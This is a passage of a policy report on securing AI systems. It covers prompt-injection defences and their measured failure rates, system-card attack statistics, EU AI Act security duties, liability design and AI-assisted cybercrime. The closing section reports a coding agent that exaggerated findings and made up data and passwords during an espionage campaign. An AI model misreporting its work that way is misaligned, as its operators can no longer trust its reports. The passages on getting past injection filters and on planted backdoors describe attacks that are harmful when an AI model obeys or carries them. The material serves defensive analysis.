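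| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-injection defences in the first row, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign had been 2%. StruQ, which trains a model to take instructions from only one channel, did no better than the other defences. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many legitimate messages.

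The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them in different ways. Their automated attackers also had advantages that an outsider would usually lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence score after each try. The competition results partly address that objection, because participants had only limited information and together succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. The 100% combines the results of hundreds of people, however, and no single participant necessarily succeeded every time.

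None of the twelve defences was designed to restrict what a hijacked model could do. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training and filters, but little evidence for or against designs such as CaMeL, which do impose such restrictions. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having as one part of a defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks and need few resources.

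### What repeated tries do to a small percentage

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The housing office receives 100,000 letters a year, so if one in a thousand carried an injection, it would face 100 attacks. Even if the assistant resisted 99% of them, the office would be more likely than not to suffer a successful attack within the year.

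The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can show. Suppose testers make 300 independent tries and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, the rate that gave the office a 63% chance of at least one successful attack. When every try fails, dividing three by the number of tries gives the approximate upper limit on the success rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, and at that rate 100 hostile letters would still have nearly a 10% chance of producing a success.

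Repeating an attack tends to gain less than the formula predicts, because real attempts are rarely independent. When CAISI ran each attack in its five-task set 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Evidently, some attacks kept failing however often they were repeated, while others worked within the first few attempts.

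Attackers who learn between tries succeed more often than the formula predicts. They notice which wording got a partial response, drop what failed and build on the rest. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% per try and rises by one percentage point after every ten tries, it is only 10% on the hundredth try. But the chance of at least one success in those hundred tries is 99.7%, compared with 63% for an attacker whose chance stays at 1%.

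Learning also undermines the calculation about 300 failures. The 95% accounts for bad luck in the tries the testers made, but not for attacks they didn't think of. If all 300 tries were variations on two ideas, the test covered only those two ideas. The testers couldn't have drawn a random sample of possible attacks, because no complete collection of them exists.

Attackers learn faster when they see more of a system's responses and see them sooner. A chatbot's user gets an answer in seconds, whereas an applicant to the housing office may wait weeks for a decision and never sees the draft. The office can limit what attackers learn by leaving technical error messages out of its replies. It should also investigate blocked actions promptly, while the attacker is still guessing.

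### Current attack success rates

Developers publish test results in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), TechRepublic (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*) and Cross (*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026) reported the figures below from four system cards in 2026.

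| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding agent, 200 tries | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, one try | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same agent, by the 200th try | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, adaptive attacks, 200 tries per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
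| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The same test as Opus 4.8 | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Indirect injections, average over OpenAI's test settings | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Indirect injections, OpenAI's tests | 2.87% (published as 97.13% robustness) | Cross |

Some of these results are far better than anything in the 2025 experiments, which gives buyers good reason to prefer a recent model. But the table doesn't reliably rank the models. Opus 4.8 appears to do worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, but that may only be because Anthropic made the test harder. The results for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on what the agent was doing and how many times the attacker could try.

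The unit behind an attack success rate also matters. If 0.41% is the share of individual tries that succeeded, 200 independent tries at that rate would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 tries worked, the model is much safer. A legal limit of, say, 1% would be nearly meaningless unless the law also specified the test and the unit.

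In OpenAI's tests of direct injection, attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol. These results look better than those for indirect injection, but the indirect results are more relevant to an office that reads mail from strangers. OpenAI generated the direct attacks on GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses automatically, and automated attackers can miss what people find. TechRepublic also points out that the percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use, which depends on how many attackers try and what the agent has permission to do.

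Comparisons are more informative when one outside organization runs the same attacks on several companies' models. About a year after its first report, CAISI wrote that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable than leading American ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming competitions.

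Some competitions let anyone attack a set of models, and the organisers turn the successful attacks into a test for later models. Gray Swan has released its scenarios, its judging system and 95 attacks that worked on an open-weight model, Qwen-3-VL-235B, but on no closed model. It gives the leading developers the attacks on their own models so that they can train defences, but it holds back part of the data to keep the benchmark a fair test. It plans new competitions every quarter. A competition's success rate isn't comparable with a system card's, because it depends on who entered and which models they thought worth attacking. Thousands of clumsy attempts can also lower the rate and make a weak system look strong.

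The table does not include the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A score for Fable 5 or GPT-6 Sol doesn't carry over to its successor, and it is even weaker evidence about a competitor's model, such as Google's Gemini 4.

### Who runs the test

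Providers do most of the testing, and they are well placed to do it because they can examine the weights, know the defences and can repair a weakness before release. But they also lose money if a bad result delays the product. A provider that tests its own system chooses the attacks, the number of tries, the definition of success and which results to publish. It can make the system look good without lying, for example by stopping the tests a little early.

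The conflict of interest continues after release. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples itself. It concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a complaint against its own product.

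Self-testing can still be candid. Anthropic published the 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6, and Google DeepMind researchers helped break Google's Model Armor. A rule that banned self-testing would exclude the best-informed testers. A better rule would also require an outside test, and let the outside tester choose the attacks and publish the result without the provider's approval.

Paid outside testers who hope the provider will hire them again have a milder version of the same problem, and companies that sell security products benefit from alarming results. Public institutes don't have those incentives, although they may favour their own country's companies and can test only a few systems. Gray Swan gives the British and American institutes its full competition data, so they can run the benchmark without relying on a developer's account of it.

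A national institute is unlikely to test one city's housing assistant. The city could hire a tester, perhaps jointly with other cities that use the same product, and have the tester report to the city's security officer rather than to the manager who bought the assistant. The city would need the provider's permission to attack anything on the provider's servers, so the contract should include that permission.

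### What a certificate can say and when to retest

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that an honest tester can at most try hard to break it and fail. A certificate for the housing assistant might therefore state that, over two weeks, four testers who knew the defences made 3,000 attempts, using only letters, to get version 4.2 to send a household's file to an outside address, and that none succeeded. It should also list the kinds of attack they did not test, such as poisoned records and stolen logins. If it gives an upper limit on the success rate, it should state that the limit applies only to attacks like those tried.

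It can't honestly say that the assistant is "secure against prompt injection". OpenAI accepted a similar limit on its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In a September 2026 addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A certificate describes one version of one system, so a change to that system can make it out of date. A new model needs a new test even if it is otherwise better, because it may resist the old attacks but have weaknesses of its own, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A new tool gives a hijacked assistant another way to do harm. If the office lets the assistant change payment details, an injection that once spoiled a draft could redirect someone's rent. A new data source lets new people put text in front of the model. Connecting the landlords'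 database, for instance, would give every landlord in it a possible way to inject instructions. Wider permissions also call for a retest, as does a newly published kind of attack, even if the system has not changed.

The office can't run a two-week exercise every time someone edits the system prompt. For small changes, it could run the saved attacks automatically and have a person spend a day attacking the part that changed. It could repeat the full exercise whenever the system gets a new model, tool or data source, and at least once a year. The office needs to know about changes for this to work, so its contract should require the provider to give notice before replacing the model and to keep the old version running while the city tests the new one. But the provider should install urgent security repairs immediately, and the city should test them afterwards.

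## Assigning legal duties to secure AI systems

The housing office can insist on a security test, or on repairs afterwards, only if a contract or a law obliges someone to provide them. A law that only told companies to "be secure" would be of little use, because every AI system fails against some attack and a court would have no standard for judging a company's efforts. A workable duty specifies who must act, what they must do or achieve, how they must prove it, and what happens if they fail.

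### The supply chain under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most detailed security rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and deciding who receives public benefits. They also include AI that serves as a safety component of products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. If a housing office in the EU used an assistant that weighs a household's income and health to suggest its priority, the assistant would come under Annex III, because the Act counts housing assistance among essential public benefits. The assistant's provider might claim the exemption for AI that only does preparatory work, but systems that profile people don't qualify, and this one almost certainly does profile them.

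| Who | At the housing office | Main security duty |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model | The company whose language model runs inside the assistant | Give technical information to companies that build on the model and, if it is among the most capable, protect the model itself (Articles 53 and 55) |
| Component supplier | A company whose document-search tool is part of the assistant | Agree in writing what information, access and help the provider will get (Article 25) |
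| Provider | The company that sells the assistant | Make the whole system secure and document how (Articles 15 and 16) |
| Deployer | The city | Follow the provider's instructions, supervise the assistant and keep its logs (Article 26) |

The provider is responsible for the whole assistant, including the parts it bought, so it depends on what its suppliers will disclose. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act, made breaches of the written-agreement rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new clause refers to "providers and operators", but the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention component suppliers. A company that sells only an ordinary software tool may therefore escape the fine.

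A city that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would be giving it a high-risk purpose, and the Act would treat the city as the provider even if it never meant to become one. The chatbot's original provider would then have to give the city technical documentation, information on known limitations and access for testing, unless it had "clearly specified" that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might well be enough, and it would leave the city with all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out. The city's lawyers should check for such a sentence before anyone configures the chatbot.

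### Article 15, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the security duty in five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Still, the paragraph suggests that a provider's duty continues after the sale, so the provider has to respond if a new kind of attack defeats the system a year later.

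Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage standard ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity by name. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 contains the matching duty for security. It requires the instructions to give the level of cybersecurity the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A city that wants attack results broken down by task and number of tries should cite that clause.

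Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults that no attacker causes, while paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, probably because a provider has more control over its own mistakes than over other people's attacks.

The general rule in paragraph 5 is that a system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. It must also include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

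| Named in Article 15 | Example at the housing office | Difficulty with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters the old decisions before fine-tuning | The Article mentions only training data, and the assistant also relies on records it looks up |
| Model poisoning | The language model already has a backdoor when the provider fine-tunes it | The Article mentions only components used in training, and an intruder could swap the finished weights |
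| Adversarial examples | An applicant doctors a scanned payslip | The model must make "a mistake", and it is debatable whether obeying a stranger is one |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone questions the assistant until it reveals an old applicant's details | The Article doesn't state which information it protects |
| Model flaws | A weakness in the model's design helps an attacker | The term has no established meaning in machine learning, according to Nolte and colleagues |

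The general rule already covers anyone who changes what the system does, so most of these difficulties matter less than they seem to. The rule does not cover theft of the weights, because copying them does not change the system's use, outputs or performance. The duty to prevent theft therefore depends on the words "confidentiality attacks".

"Where appropriate" qualifies the list of measures but not the general rule, so it doesn't let a provider ignore an attack because defending against it is expensive. A provider whose product never reads images can leave out defences against doctored scans, but it can't leave out defences against poisoned records merely because they would delay the launch. Nolte and colleagues read the paragraph as requiring a separate assessment of each component. A regulator could usefully begin an inspection by asking which measures the provider left out and why.

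A successful attack doesn't by itself put the provider in breach. Article 9, on risk management, allows some residual risk but requires the provider to keep it at an acceptable level. The Act leaves the provider to decide what is acceptable, subject to later review by a regulator or court.

The phrase "third parties" is a weakness because it probably does not cover the provider's own executives and engineers, who are the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Recital 76, the Act's explanatory note on the subject, has the same problem because it refers to "malicious third parties". Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, although many protections against insiders are organisational, such as requiring two people to approve a release.

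### Whether Article 15 covers prompt injection

Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection but very probably covers it. An applicant who hides instructions in a letter is allowed to send letters to the office but not to direct its software. The hidden text changes the assistant's output by exploiting a vulnerability, so the attack satisfies the general rule. Nolte and colleagues also regard the list of attacks as open-ended. They propose that a vulnerability is specific to AI if replacing the model with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules would remove it. A fixed program that copied dates from a form would ignore a sentence telling it to recommend top priority, so prompt injection meets their criterion.

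The draft European standard on the subject, prEN 18282 (2026), supports this reading by defining both direct and indirect prompt injection. It defines them separately from adversarial examples, which it limits to inputs with a "small perturbation", so a paragraph of hidden instructions is unlikely to count as an adversarial example.

A jailbreak by a caseworker is harder to classify, because the caseworker is an authorised user. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but a provider could plausibly argue that its customer's employee is not an "unauthorised third party". Drafters of a new law can avoid this dispute by explicitly covering both instructions hidden in material the system reads and authorised users who exceed their authority.

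### Duties for the most capable models

The housing assistant's provider can't protect model weights stored on another company's servers. Article 55 requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them against attacks and to give each model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Nolte and colleagues found that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use the same word for "adequate" here and "appropriate" in Article 15, although "adequate" sounds weaker in English.

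These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is voluntary. A company that signs it must name the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders other than states and its own insiders, and adopt a list of controls. It must:

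- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and transit
- review at least every six months which people and programs can reach them
- run background checks on staff who could read or change them
- check training data for signs of tampering.

A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains how in its report to the EU's AI Office. The code suggests RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels, as one source for comparison. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, and can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual circumstances.

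These security controls don't apply to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model for free. It makes much less sense for tampering. If an intruder planted a backdoor in a less capable model that a thousand public offices rent, the existence of a better model elsewhere would not protect those offices. The exemption follows from the code's focus on unauthorised release, access and theft. A revised code could keep the exemption for controls that protect a model's secrecy and remove it for controls that prevent tampering.

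### The draft standard and the Cyber Resilience Act

"Appropriate" security means little to a small provider without more detail, which EU product law usually supplies through harmonised standards. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a provider who follows it complies with the law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a standard must set requirements that someone can check, and not only make recommendations, to create this presumption.

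prEN 18282 is the draft meant to do this for Article 15. A provider using it would describe the system and its surroundings, list the vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks matter, choose measures, test them and document the results. The testing rules include what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, when to test again, and red-teaming of the combined system. For each of the five items in Article 15, the draft has separate requirements on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. They take up about eleven pages, while threats to generative AI, including language models, get about one. The balance suits the text of Article 15 better than the problems of an office that reads strangers' letters.

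The draft lets a provider use an alternative when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", provided it justifies the alternative in writing. The standard needs a clause like this because defences go out of date within months. But the clause also makes the standard less useful as a checklist, because an inspector has to judge the justification. The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

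It also uses "model manipulation" to mean only model poisoning, and extends "data poisoning" to documents a system retrieves while running. A contract that uses either term should define it.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, sets security rules for connected devices and software, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. The amended AI Act treats a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. One of those conditions is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection Article 15 requires, so a provider that had checked only passwords and software updates, without AI-specific testing, wouldn't qualify. The overlap mainly reduces paperwork. It may not help the housing office's provider, because the Cyber Resilience Act largely leaves out services that customers use only through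 a website.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Article 15 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union says the delay was needed because standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. It argues that keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs without justification. The Commission had asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but prEN 18282 did not go out for formal comment until 7 May 2026, and its publication is planned for January 2027.

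The EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the postponement in their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, and civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights criticised the wider package as a retreat from digital rights. The strongest security objection is that attackers can act before harmonised standards are ready. A delay also penalises companies that prepared on time and gives industry members of standards committees less reason to hurry.

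The EU's case is still reasonable for requirements that nobody yet knows how to measure, but it is weak for simple precautions such as keeping logs and limiting an assistant's permissions, which providers could have adopted in 2026 without a standard. Applicants to the housing office have some protection in the meantime, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires appropriate security for their personal data. The GDPR protects them less if a hidden instruction moves someone else up the waiting list.

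A provider that lawfully sold one copy of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that bought its assistant in 2026 could therefore go without the protection of Article 15 for almost four years.

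The rule may also discourage improvements. Replacing the assistant's language model with one that better resists injection could count as a significant change and bring the full requirements into force early, so a provider might keep the weaker model. Commission guidance could prevent this by stating that a security upgrade is not a significant change.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

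The United States has no federal law that imposes a general duty to secure AI systems. NIST is writing two guides, both voluntary for private companies. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues released the first draft of one, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, in December 2025. It adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks made with AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a workshop the next month called for consistent terms and a profile that stays stable over time. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November 2026.

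The other guide, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is more practical. It will select and adapt controls from the catalogue that federal agencies already use. NIST plans separate overlays for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. By October 2026 it had posted a concept paper and an outline of the predictive overlay. That month, it also replaced "AI Systems" in the project's title with "Super Intelligence Systems". An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though older documents keep their wording. Contracts that refer to NIST guidance should therefore cite the publication number as well as the title, and searches for recent federal rules should include both terms.

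California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but narrow. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and modification. It sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by publishing an unambitious plan and keeping to it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers. Neither law is aimed at the company that sells a housing assistant. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template framework that draws on SB 53 and the EU code, so a developer may be able to use much of the same document for both.

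In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule might help a family whose data an agent leaked on its own, but it is less clear that a leak would count as "unintended" if an attacker caused it deliberately.

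The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and, unlike Article 15, names indirect prompt injection among the risks. Its thirteen principles cover areas such as supply chains, testing and updates. In AGORA's unofficial copy, *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, each principle identifies whom it mainly applies to, such as developers, system operators or data custodians, so a small council can find its own duties without reading the developer's. In the UK government's *Government response on cyber security for AI*, ministers also promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that build the most powerful systems.

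The standards body ETSI based its technical specification TS 104 223 on the code, as Sotiropoulos explains in the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, and later made it a European standard, EN 304 223. Following this standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, because the Commission asked other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that. Their standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, but a city could already require EN 304 223 in a contract.

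China's binding rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures* of 2023, apply to services offered to the public, so an assistant that only caseworkers use would probably fall outside them. Official technical requirements from 2024 set numerical thresholds, which European law lacks. Providers must reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, and must have people check at least 4,000 items from the training data, of which 96% must pass. These thresholds are easy to enforce because they are precise, but the checks are mainly meant to find prohibited content and would do almost nothing against a backdoor. If 250 of 260 million documents were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including even one.

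### An outcome, a list of controls or liability

Suppose a hidden instruction gets the housing assistant to email 40 households' files to a stranger, even though the provider had tested the system and installed the usual filters. The legal consequences depend on how the legislator wrote the duty.

A law could require an outcome, such as "the system shall not disclose personal data to unauthorised people". Providers could then choose their own methods, and the rule wouldn't go out of date when those methods changed. Taken literally, though, the provider would break the law whenever an attack succeeded, even if no competent provider could have stopped it. Careful companies might leave the market, or courts might soften the rule until it meant "take appropriate measures", as Article 15 does. In that case, both sides in a dispute over a leak would pay experts to argue about which measures were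 appropriate.

An outcome rule works better when ordinary software can enforce the outcome even after an attacker has taken over the model. One such rule is "No file may go to an address outside the register unless a named official has approved it." The provider can't promise that the model will ignore hostile letters, but it can build a system that blocks unapproved emails. An inspector can test compliance in an afternoon. But the rule covers only the harms the legislator thought of, so it wouldn't stop a hostile letter from influencing a draft decision.

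The law can list the controls a provider must install. Compliance is easy to inspect, small companies know what is required of them, and the approach suits precautions that change slowly, such as encryption, logs and limits on access. But a provider that installed every listed control has complied with the rule, so the 40 households have no claim under it after the leak. Microsoft's Copilot had three sensible safeguards, and the EchoLeak attack got past all of them. A list written a few years ago might well have required an injection filter without addressing permissions. Letting companies substitute an equivalent control, as the EU code does, keeps the law from entrenching bad practice, but inspectors then need enough expertise to recognise a poor substitute.

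Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company and makes it pay for the harm. Of the three approaches, it is the only one designed to compensate the households. It can also lead a company to spend roughly the right amount on security. Suppose the office can expect one such leak a year, doing €80,000 of harm, and tighter permissions would prevent 90% of these leaks for €30,000 a year. The permissions would prevent an average of €72,000 of harm a year, more than they cost, so a provider that had to pay for all the harm would install them.

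The calculation holds only if the provider pays for the leaks. If victims could trace only one leak in four to its cause, the expected saving would fall to €18,000, and the permissions would cost the provider more than they saved. If the contract capped the provider's liability at €20,000 a year, the permissions could save it no more than that. Liability gives the provider even less reason to prevent a corrupted waiting list, because a family that another household overtakes never learns of it. Even if the family did, it would struggle to put a monetary value on six more months in temporary accommodation.

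A sensible law would use each approach for different things, because each fails in different cases. It could require a few outcomes that software can enforce, list the controls that are unlikely to change, and rely on liability for leaks and other harms that victims can discover. Protecting the waiting list would depend on the required outcomes and the listed controls.

When nobody could have fully prevented an attack, liability depends largely on who has to prove what. Hackers stole data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the theft didn't in itself prove the agency's security inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security had been appropriate. The court also accepted that fear of the data being misused can count as damage. The rule on proof is a fair compromise for AI, since the organisation that runs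 a system can examine it and the victims can't. It also gives that organisation a strong reason to keep its test results.

### When the fault is in the purchased model

Applicants to the housing office don't know which company made the language model and shouldn't have to find out. Under the GDPR, they can claim compensation from the city, which decides how their data is used. If the provider also handled the data and shares responsibility, they can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

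The new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Victims don't have to prove negligence, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce either company's liability. But the directive covers only injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of private data, so it excludes a leak that leaves the files intact and causes their owners no harm beyond anxiety.

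The city would then try to recover its costs, and who bears them should depend on what went wrong. If the model contained a backdoor, the company that trained it was in the best position to prevent the leak, and neither the city nor the provider had much chance of finding the backdoor. If an ordinary prompt injection succeeded, that company has a good defence, because every language model is open to injection and the provider knew this when it let the assistant email anyone. If the provider had restricted the assistant to emailing registered addresses and the city's administrator turned the restriction off, the city should bear the cost.

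In practice, contracts may change this, because model makers commonly limit their liability in their terms of use. The written agreement under Article 25 entitles the provider to information and help but not compensation. With an open-weight model, there may be no negotiated agreement. The Act exempts suppliers of most free, open-source components from Article 25's requirement, but not the makers of general-purpose models. It doesn't specify how a company that posts weights for anyone to download can reach a written agreement with each provider that uses them. A provider that builds on such a model should assume it will pay for the model's faults itself.

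A legislator could settle this by making the provider liable to the city for the whole system and giving the provider a right, which standard terms can't remove, to recover from the model's maker. Until then, the city has to negotiate terms with the provider. Their contract should exclude data leaks from any cap on the provider's liability, state who pays if a fault in the model causes a leak, and require the provider to carry insurance, because a small provider could go bankrupt after a leak and be unable to pay.

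## Keeping generative AI from being used for cybercrime

The kind of model that drafts letters for a city's caseworkers can also help a criminal break into the city's ordinary computers. The city can lose its files this way even if its housing assistant is well secured, because the criminal never has to touch the assistant. Duties to secure AI systems therefore do little to prevent these attacks. The rules that could help apply to the criminals and to the companies whose models they use.

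### What AI adds to a crime

To extort money from an organisation, an attacker has to find a target, get in, take something valuable and persuade the victim to pay, and models can help with each step. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who used models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies so that they could write to the people with the most access. Models can also write the lures, which are messages meant to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. Clumsy wording used to give many lures away, but a model can write them fluently in the victim's own language.

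Models can also look for flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Google reported the first case it had seen of criminals having an AI-developed exploit for a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. The exploit got around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though the attackers would still have needed each victim's password. They planned to use it on many victims at once. Google inferred that AI had helped develop the exploit because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack.

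AI has lowered the cost of cybercrime much more than it has changed the methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes operations that relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and none that depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster.

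Lower costs can still matter a great deal, because they can expose small organisations that were never worth a skilled attacker's time. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers either spent months on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. Suppose a tailored attack on a small council takes €5,000 of skilled work and has a 1% chance of bringing in €100,000. The expected return is €1,000, which is less than the attack costs. If an agent can do the work for €50, the attack is profitable even if the agent is ten times less likely to succeed, because the expected return is then €100.

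### Two cases from 2025 and the doubts about them

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a data-extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. These included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand and wrote each a ransom note asking for between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of using ransomware to lock the victims' computers.

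Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports a more automated operation, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Claude exaggerated its findings, sometimes made up data, and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

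The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the work and doesn't measure how much skill the attackers needed. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had done the hardest part, building the software framework that ran the agents. Klein thought the operation would have taken about ten people without AI. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, objected that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that Claude's unreliability might explain why so few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

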